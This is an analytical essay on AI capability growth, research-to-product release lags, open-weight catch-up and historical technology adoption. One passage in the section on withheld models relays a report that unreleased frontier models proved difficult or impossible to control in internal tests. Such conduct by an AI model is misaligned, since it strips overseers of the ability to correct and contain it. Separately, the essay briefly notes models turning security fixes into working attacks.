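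A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch scored the curves on how well they predicted later results. For ECI, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, in case a busier release schedule had made progress look faster. The broad conclusions held in all four.

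On ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across those measures, showing an immediate jump and then a trend two to three times steeper. Several smooth curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate of growth. The separate lines also benefited from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in mid-2024 would have known where to divide the models.

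WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. That would explain the result, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

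Epoch AI later repeated the ECI comparison with data up to 1 September 2026. The top score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning trend would have been. On this measure, the initial jump accounts for a quarter of that gap and faster growth for the rest.

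### Whether growth sped up too early

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the faster growth. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch's researchers fitted two connected lines to ECI and looked for the date at which the slope changed. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ends before o1-preview's release.

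The method explains part of this, because it required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. When scores jump, a connected line has to start climbing beforehand to reach the higher scores in time. Epoch's two lines from September 2026 cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, although neither includes a reasoning model from before September. The date of one model probably mattered too. The earlier data had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later data separate a May version at 127.2 from a September version at 132.7, so the earlier analysis seems to have counted the higher score about four months too soon. The same method put the change in METR's time horizons in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with a smaller speed-up of 40%.

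Such corrections do not remove the objection. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025. Their average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a period of growth at about 11 points a year. The reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year is a modest increase over that later rate.

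How flat the first year was depends heavily on GPT-4's score, estimated at 126 with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models had been improving fairly steadily all along. The real cause of any speedup may also be something other than whether a model is labeled as reasoning. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, gave models more computing power at answer time and had them write out their reasoning. Heavier reinforcement learning could have improved models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning.

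Capabilities therefore very probably started growing faster at some point in 2024, but the evidence that reasoning research caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that it happened. The deployment argument depends on both claims. If extra computing power caused most of the speed-up, better reasoning methods would bring autonomous systems forward by less than the steep trend suggests.

### Work that no program can check

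The measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's older results support the warning. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than under an automatic check. A follow-up study did find similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting levels.

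The tasks in the November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new tests for AI systems, as METR's own staff do. The staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, whose framework of invention and diffusion was discussed earlier, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

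These findings show how good models are at judgement, but the premise is about how quickly they improve. A model could fail at designing tests and still be improving quickly. There is no series of judgement tasks going back to 2023, like the one METR has for software, to measure that improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that the gap appears even in technical work. Naam compared the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

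The size of the gap is a problem for anyone who treats benchmark horizons as a description of office work, but less of one for the first premise, because a horizon 33 times shorter can still double just as often. The slow growth is a bigger problem for the premise, but it covers only four months, and there are no comparable figures from before reasoning models to show whether growth on real work has sped up since. The premise is therefore well supported for checkable tasks and untested for most others. This limit matters because some jobs, such as a purchasing manager's, consist largely of judgements that nobody scores.

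### An uneven scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling in the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

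They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did on all twelve scores they used.

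The uneven scale seems unlikely to have created the acceleration. The models in the flat stretch date mostly from the GPT-4 era, so easy gains there would exaggerate growth before reasoning models and hide a later speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to task length. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's trend therefore seems to follow ability well, even where its figures in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

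Their warning about longer tasks is more troubling. The tasks they analysed reached about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that. If it flattened again among longer tasks, horizons would double quickly with little improvement in ability. Doubling times measured on longer tasks, such as those in the November update, are therefore harder to interpret than earlier ones.

The human times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every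 version, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

ECI has a similar weakness. A point has no meaning outside the index, so "more than twice as fast" holds only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160.

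### A gain that can happen only once

Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the computing power used to train a model. A company can then increase reinforcement learning tenfold while raising total computing power by only 9%. A second tenfold increase would bring the total to about twice the original, and a third would bring it to about eleven times the original. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computing power, so any progress that came from scaling it up from almost nothing should slow down.

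Developers seem to have used up much of this room quickly. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3, released in April 2025, took about a tenth as much computing power as pretraining. Three months later, xAI implied in its launch presentation that Grok 4 used as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, though Epoch thinks the true figure may be lower. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 on ECI (146.9 against 147.1). The comparison is loose because the models come from different companies, but it hardly suggests that more reinforcement learning guaranteed a large gain.

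In the summer of 2025, the evidence leaned towards the sceptics. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the scale-up would produce an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

Epoch AI had made a related forecast in May 2025, that gains from reasoning training could slow within about a year. The ECI record over the following year moved like this:

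| Period | Record at start and end | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2025 | 147.1 (o3) to 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 points |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 150.3 to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 21 points |

In October 2025, the forecast seemed to be coming true early, because the pace had fallen almost to that of the older, non-reasoning models. Six months later, the record had more than caught up, and the gain for the year as a whole was about 14 points, the same as the long-run trend for reasoning models. Scores paused again after Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line was 2 points higher. But a two-month pause is ordinary for this index, and the one after o1 lasted more than three months.

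Time horizons show a similar trend, but with much more uncertainty. They rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 115 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time was seven months and there was no speedup. The evidence against a slowdown in that period therefore comes mostly from ECI.

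The general slowdown had not arrived on schedule, but Epoch's forecast was about the gains from *reasoning training*, and an overall index can't separate those from the gains from developers' other improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests another possible source of growth, AI's own contribution to research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the assessment is right, scaling up reinforcement learning may have been a one-off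 gain, with growth staying fast because the resulting models were good enough to help build their successors.

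## How long research results take to reach released products

The second premise is that release lags are short and getting shorter. A list of only recent successes would make lags look short, so the table also includes older methods that took years to reach products. The table measures lags in calendar months. Most release dates since 2024 come from Epoch AI's model data.

| Method | First public result | First product | Gap in months |
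|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for agents that use a screen, keyboard and mouse (OpenAI's Universe) | December 2016 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, January 2025 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning on small web tasks (World of Bits) | August 2017 | Computer-Using Agent, January 2025 | 89 |
| Planning in games without knowing the rules (MuZero) | November 2019 | Video compression at YouTube, February 2022 | 27 |
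| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 32 |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning (o1) | September 2024 | Computer-Using Agent, January 2025 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning (o1) | September 2024 | Deep research, February 2025 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning (o1) | September 2024 | Codex, May 2025 | 8 |

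In the slowest cases, an essential part of the product did not exist yet. The web agents of 2016 and 2017 learned to click buttons and fill in short forms on simple pages. They couldn't read a page well enough to make sensible guesses, and random clicks rarely earn a reward. Models that could interpret both text and screenshots came years later, and OpenAI built its Computer-Using Agent by adding reinforcement learning to one of them, GPT-4o. In October 2024, Anthropic had already offered developers a model that could operate a computer, and counting that as the first product would shorten both gaps by three months.

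MuZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned on its own to play Go, chess and Atari games. YouTube used it to set how heavily each frame of a video is compressed, which cut the amount of data by about 4%. Compression suits this kind of planning program because software can compute the result of every choice, which is possible for few office tasks.

The 32-month figure for chain-of-thought prompting is misleading. Researchers at Google found that a language model solves more problems when its prompt contains examples worked out step by step. Anyone with access to a model could use this technique the day they published it, so in one sense the release lag was zero. The reasoning model, which needs no such prompt, was a further invention that took until September 2024.

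The figure for GRPO is also too long if any product counts, because DeepSeek had already used the method in DeepSeek-V2, a general chat model released in May 2024. A reasoning model needed a stronger base model as well, and DeepSeek released one, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024. R1 followed 25 days later.

The last three rows matter most for the premise because they concern recent training methods applied to existing language models. In those rows, the gap was four to eight months. It can be shorter when a company announces a model early. OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024. Deep research customers were using a version of it six weeks later, and o3 itself came out on 16 April 2025.

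### The Mathematical Olympiad result

For one result from 2025, OpenAI gave its own estimate of the lag. On 19 July, Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected the details in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the contestants, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The model earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for "several months".

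The start date is unusually reliable. Noam Brown, who worked on the model, wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but this result was so new that it surprised many researchers at OpenAI. Some of the underlying research had already reached customers, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version with an older base model.

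Two days after Wei's announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) reported the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think, and the Olympiad's president confirmed it. Eleven days later, on 1 August, Google released a Deep Think model to subscribers paying $250 a month, but it was not the model that had won gold. Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) explains that the original took hours over hard problems, while the released variant was faster and reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, also put the released variant at bronze. Epoch did not see it solve any Olympiad problem that required more creativity or an intricate proof.

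The date when a public model first matched the gold-medal result depends on how much help the model is allowed. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had released models repeatedly check and correct their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. Without the extra rounds, they scored between 21% and 38%, even with the best of 32 attempts selected. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale before the contest, so the ability was arguably public before OpenAI announced it. However, nobody had yet shown how to get it out of the model.

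DeepSeek's model, from November 2025, seems to have been the first released model to match the result with its developer's own method. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model with a second one that grades proofs. DeepSeek's model solved five of the six problems, and mathematicians assessed the solutions. The lag was therefore four months, about as long as Wei estimated, though the model came from a rival company.

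But the DeepSeek result took so much computing that few customers would pay for it. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best 64 in eight ways, for up to 16 rounds, producing as many as 8,192 revised proofs. Other companies' ordinary products were still far behind that autumn. On a set of hard proof problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google's gold-medal model scored 65.7%, and no model from another company reached 25%.

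OpenAI was slower to release its own version. After GPT-5 came out in August, Tworek was still promising a "much better version" of the Olympiad model in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Tworek said public releases now have to meet a high standard of polish. Polishing is ordinary product work, and it takes time even when the research is finished.

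A year after the original result, Cline, a company that sells a coding agent, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* that a DeepSeek model had reached gold on the 2026 problems for that price. The problems were new, so the comparison with 2025 is loose, and Cline ran the test itself. If the result holds, gold-medal performance in mathematics took four months to become available at any price and about a year to become cheap.

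### From training to release

Most models spend longer inside the company than the Olympiad result did before the public hears of them. Developers seldom give dates for this period, but a few are known:

- OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The first version came out in June 2024, which leaves two to five months in between. If Amodei meant the October version, the wait was six to nine months.
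- Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and selected outside partners had the model in April.

The three cases start from different events (the end of pretraining, training in general and first internal use), so they can't show a trend. But they suggest that a delay of a few months is normal and already was in 2022.

More is known about the final stage, when outside testers examine a nearly finished model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the cases in which somebody disclosed how long testers had access. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked the result, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

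| Model | Release | Outside access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment of testers began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR's access began 9 days before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR's access began 4 weeks before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days for Britain's AI Security Institute |
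| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days for the biosecurity group SecureBio |

Testing periods have mostly become much shorter, with GPT-5 as an exception. Companies could be releasing finished models sooner, or they could equally be finishing models later and leaving less time for testing. The testers' experience with Opus 4.6 fits the second explanation better. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, declined to give a formal assessment of the model because it would have needed significantly more time.

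Longer tests would not delay products much. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Giving the British institute that long to test Opus 4.6 would have added about three and a half weeks.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A company that keeps a method secret controls the release date only until someone else works the method out. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but the Chinese company Alibaba released a smaller open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, 11 weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, and by the end of February 2025, xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

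In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in general trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over time. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, but the first reasoning models then opened a new gap.

Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months for January to May 2026. The increase from the earlier estimate is little evidence that the lag has grown, because the new figure is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates use different methods. The first averages over levels of ability and the second over days.

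A stricter definition of "caught up" makes a bigger difference. Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if their scores are statistically hard to tell apart. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the 2026 lag grows from four months to six. The score gap also suggests a longer lag. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. The leading models need about seven months to gain that much at the reasoning models' long-run pace of 14 points a year, though they needed only four to five months at the faster pace of the winter of 2025–26.

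Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which AISI estimates would take an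 expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The longer lag on longer tasks would be consistent with open-weight developers finding long-horizon training harder, but AISI had few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. It warned that this might not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. CAISI, AISI's American government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes' findings are compatible, because a model can match the best of February and still be well behind the best of June when the leading models have just improved that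 quickly.

### Models held back

Until 2026, companies usually delayed releases because of cost, testing and polish. Anthropic instead decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in its capabilities, according to the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

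The delay was short. Anthropic developed a separate line of models, called Fable, to offer the same level of capability more widely, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5 was out by 12 June, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked it first on a hard mathematics test. That was about two months after the partners received Mythos Preview and three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

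Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April also did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5, the other model behind AISI's warning, to developers on 23 April.

By August OpenAI was also hesitating, and it paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra, over cyber risks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of its kind at a leading AI company. Three weeks later OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As with Mythos and Fable, most of the model's capabilities reached the public quickly, while the dangerous ones came under separate rules. One model can therefore have different release lags for different capabilities.

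Some models are never meant for the public. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than its best released model. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind. On that account Model 2 was an experiment, and the decision not to release it is weak evidence about safety. Its improvement over the released model was also smaller than the improvement Mythos brought earlier in the year.

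*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all.

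The sources are anonymous, and employees who are worried about safety have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. There is also public evidence of strong unreleased models, including the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills doesn't say when the companies trained these models, so the report can't be used to calculate the lag in months.

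Some insiders told Mills that the strongest models could stay inside the companies while outsiders benefit through specialised products for business, science or mathematics. That would make it hard to date the end of the release lag. The model that found the Riemann proof is still unreleased, although the proof has been public since November.

Governments may add further delays. In June 2026, investors and executives were already complaining about case-by-case decisions on who gets access to new models and asking for fixed rules, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

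If open-weight developers reach a given level of cyber ability four to seven months after the leaders, a company that withholds a model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare, which is useful but short. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

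Results from new training methods applied to existing language models have usually reached a product in four to eight months, so the first half of the premise holds for these methods. The evidence for the second half is poor.

Most of the apparent fall in the table of methods, from eight years to a few months, would appear even if nothing had changed. The table includes only methods that had reached a product by December 2026, so a method published in January 2025 can have a gap of at most 23 months, while one published in 2016 can have a gap of about a decade. The older methods also had to wait for capable language models, and that delay will not recur now that such models exist. A robot-training method published today may still have a long wait for some other missing part.

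Comparing similar cases removes most of the trend. GPT-4 took seven months from the end of pretraining to release in 2022 and 2023, and o1's methods took four to eight months to produce agents. The Olympiad result took four months to reach a released product, and Mythos-level ability took three and a half months from first internal use to general release. These intervals start at different points, and a shift of a month or two in either direction would be too small to detect.

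More frequent releases do not necessarily mean that research results reach products sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next main model, GPT-4 Turbo, almost eight months later. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the company released six numbered models, one every 52 days on average. These models may have spent just as long in development as earlier ones, because a company that works on several models in parallel could release one every month and still keep each in-house for six months.

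A new version number also doesn't guarantee an improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0, and the total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. OpenAI released that gain in five steps, though it might once have done so in a single release.

More frequent releases shorten the lag by reducing the time a finished improvement waits for the next release. If improvements are finished at random times, the average wait is half the interval between releases. That was about four months for the 237 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and it is 26 days at the current interval of 52 days. OpenAI's customers therefore get a finished improvement about three months sooner than in 2023. A saving that large can't be repeated, because even daily releases would shorten the average wait by less than 26 days.

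Withholding models has the opposite effect, but an average of release lags leaves it out because a model that is never released, such as Model 2, has no release date. If companies keep the models that Mills describes internal, the measured lag could stay at a few months, or even fall, while the best research results stop reaching the public.

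## How long released products take to reach wide use

The adoption lag begins when a product goes on sale. Economists' estimates of similar lags for earlier technologies range from a few years to more than a century, largely because they measure between different events. These estimates are relevant to the third premise, that limited capability has held autonomous systems back more than cost, law or organisation. If an earlier technology worked well for decades before most people used it, something other than capability delayed its adoption.

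### From the laboratory to the first sale

*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. On average, firms brought these innovations to market about seven years after the last academic finding they needed. Larger firms took about four and a half months longer for each extra billion dollars of annual sales.

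Mansfield counted only findings from the fifteen years before a product came out, which excluded longer lags. This limit seems to have made little difference, because Gellman's earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no such limit and its average lag was 7.2 years. Mansfield (1998) updated the survey and found that the lag was significantly shorter by 1986–94.

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used citations between scientific papers and found that research takes about three years to pass between universities and firms. Firms therefore seem to have known about many findings well before they sold anything based on them.

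Mansfield measured the time from research to product release. Recent AI training methods have taken only four to eight months, but the companies that developed them also sold the products, while the firms Mansfield studied had to adopt other people's work. Measured from the early research on agents for simple web pages, the lag for AI was also more than seven years.

### From invention to arrival in a country

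The longest averages come from comparisons between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, with a median of 35 years. The average in the version published in 2010 is 45 years.

Few records show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from how the technology's use later grew. They model a technology as a series of improving versions. The first versions a country adopts add more to its output than later ones do, so use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Under this model, a country where use is still growing quickly must have started recently. For merchant steamships, which date from an American patent of 1788, they estimate adoption in 1813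 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. About a third of the estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use, often because of noisy data or events such as civil wars.

This lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people there use it, and the average includes many poor countries. It is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread within the United States.

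The trend in adoption lags is more useful than the average. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter, and this rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950. Fast adoption of AI could therefore continue a two-century-old trend, with no special contribution from recent AI research.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But the 4G figure is based on how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. A network operator can cover a city long before its residents buy new phones, just as an AI company can offer a new model to everyone on release day.

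### What delayed the electric motor

Economists' most-cited example is the electrification of American factories. Around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to a 1990 essay by the economist Paul David quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). By 1929, 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory, their share had reached about 78% (Devine, 1983).

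In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them, an arrangement called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive let firms put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

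To get these benefits, an owner usually needed a new factory, and it did not pay to scrap an old one that still worked. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

Cost delayed the adoption of electric motors, as did the need to reorganise factories. The price of electricity fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914, as large power stations and regional networks replaced factories' own generators. After 1920, industrial wages were also 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms more reason to save labour. The case still counts against the third premise, because the motors of 1900 could already turn the machines.

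| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding the product needed | First commercial introduction | 7 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Technology's arrival in a country | 45 years |
| Devine | First electric motor in a factory | Motors supply 78% of factory drive | 45 years |

The two 45-year figures match only by coincidence. The best-known figures for AI count from the release of a product that ordinary people could buy, but neither 45-year figure does.

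### AI against the computer and the internet

In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI. To compare it with earlier technologies, they dated each one from its first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives those dates, and the Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the early adoption rates for the older technologies.

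| Technology | Start date | Early adoption | Time to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 (IBM PC) | 20% after three years | 12 years |
| Internet | April 1995 (opening to commercial traffic) | 20% after two years | 5 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Nearly 40% after two years | 2 years |

The comparison depends on the start dates. Developers could already use GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. From then, AI took about four years to reach 40%, close to the internet's five. But the internet's five years are also an undercount, because people had used it for years before April 1995.

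AI's lead over the personal computer is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* puts AI use on the job at 28% after two years, similar to the 25% for personal computers. An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* accordingly described adoption at work as only as fast as the computer's. The version that Bick, Blandin and Deming published in 2026 calls it faster, and puts overall use in late 2024 at 45%. The lead at work is therefore small enough to depend on revisions of this size.

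The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), the share of adults who use generative AI rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), the share of employed people who use it for their job rises from 33.3% to 45.2%.

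AI companies released the first reasoning models and many of their coding agents during those seven quarters. Overall use rose by 9.9 points in the first year and then at a rate of 9.7 points a year, whereas growth might have sped up if capability set the pace of adoption. The steady growth is only weak evidence against the third premise, because adoption curves tend to be fairly straight in the middle whatever drives them, and the people who had not tried AI by 2026 were probably harder to win over.

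### Trying AI, using it daily and relying on it

Most adoption figures count people who use AI at all, and the share falls quickly as the definition gets stricter.

| Kind of use | Out of | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, at work or at home | US adults under 65 | 62% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Any use for the job | Employed US adults under 65 | 45% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Use for work in the past week | Employed US adults under 65 | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 |
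| Daily use at work | US employees | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Work with AI assistance | US work hours | 6% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The daily figure comes from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), which also found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. In February, 50% used it at least that often and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work fell.

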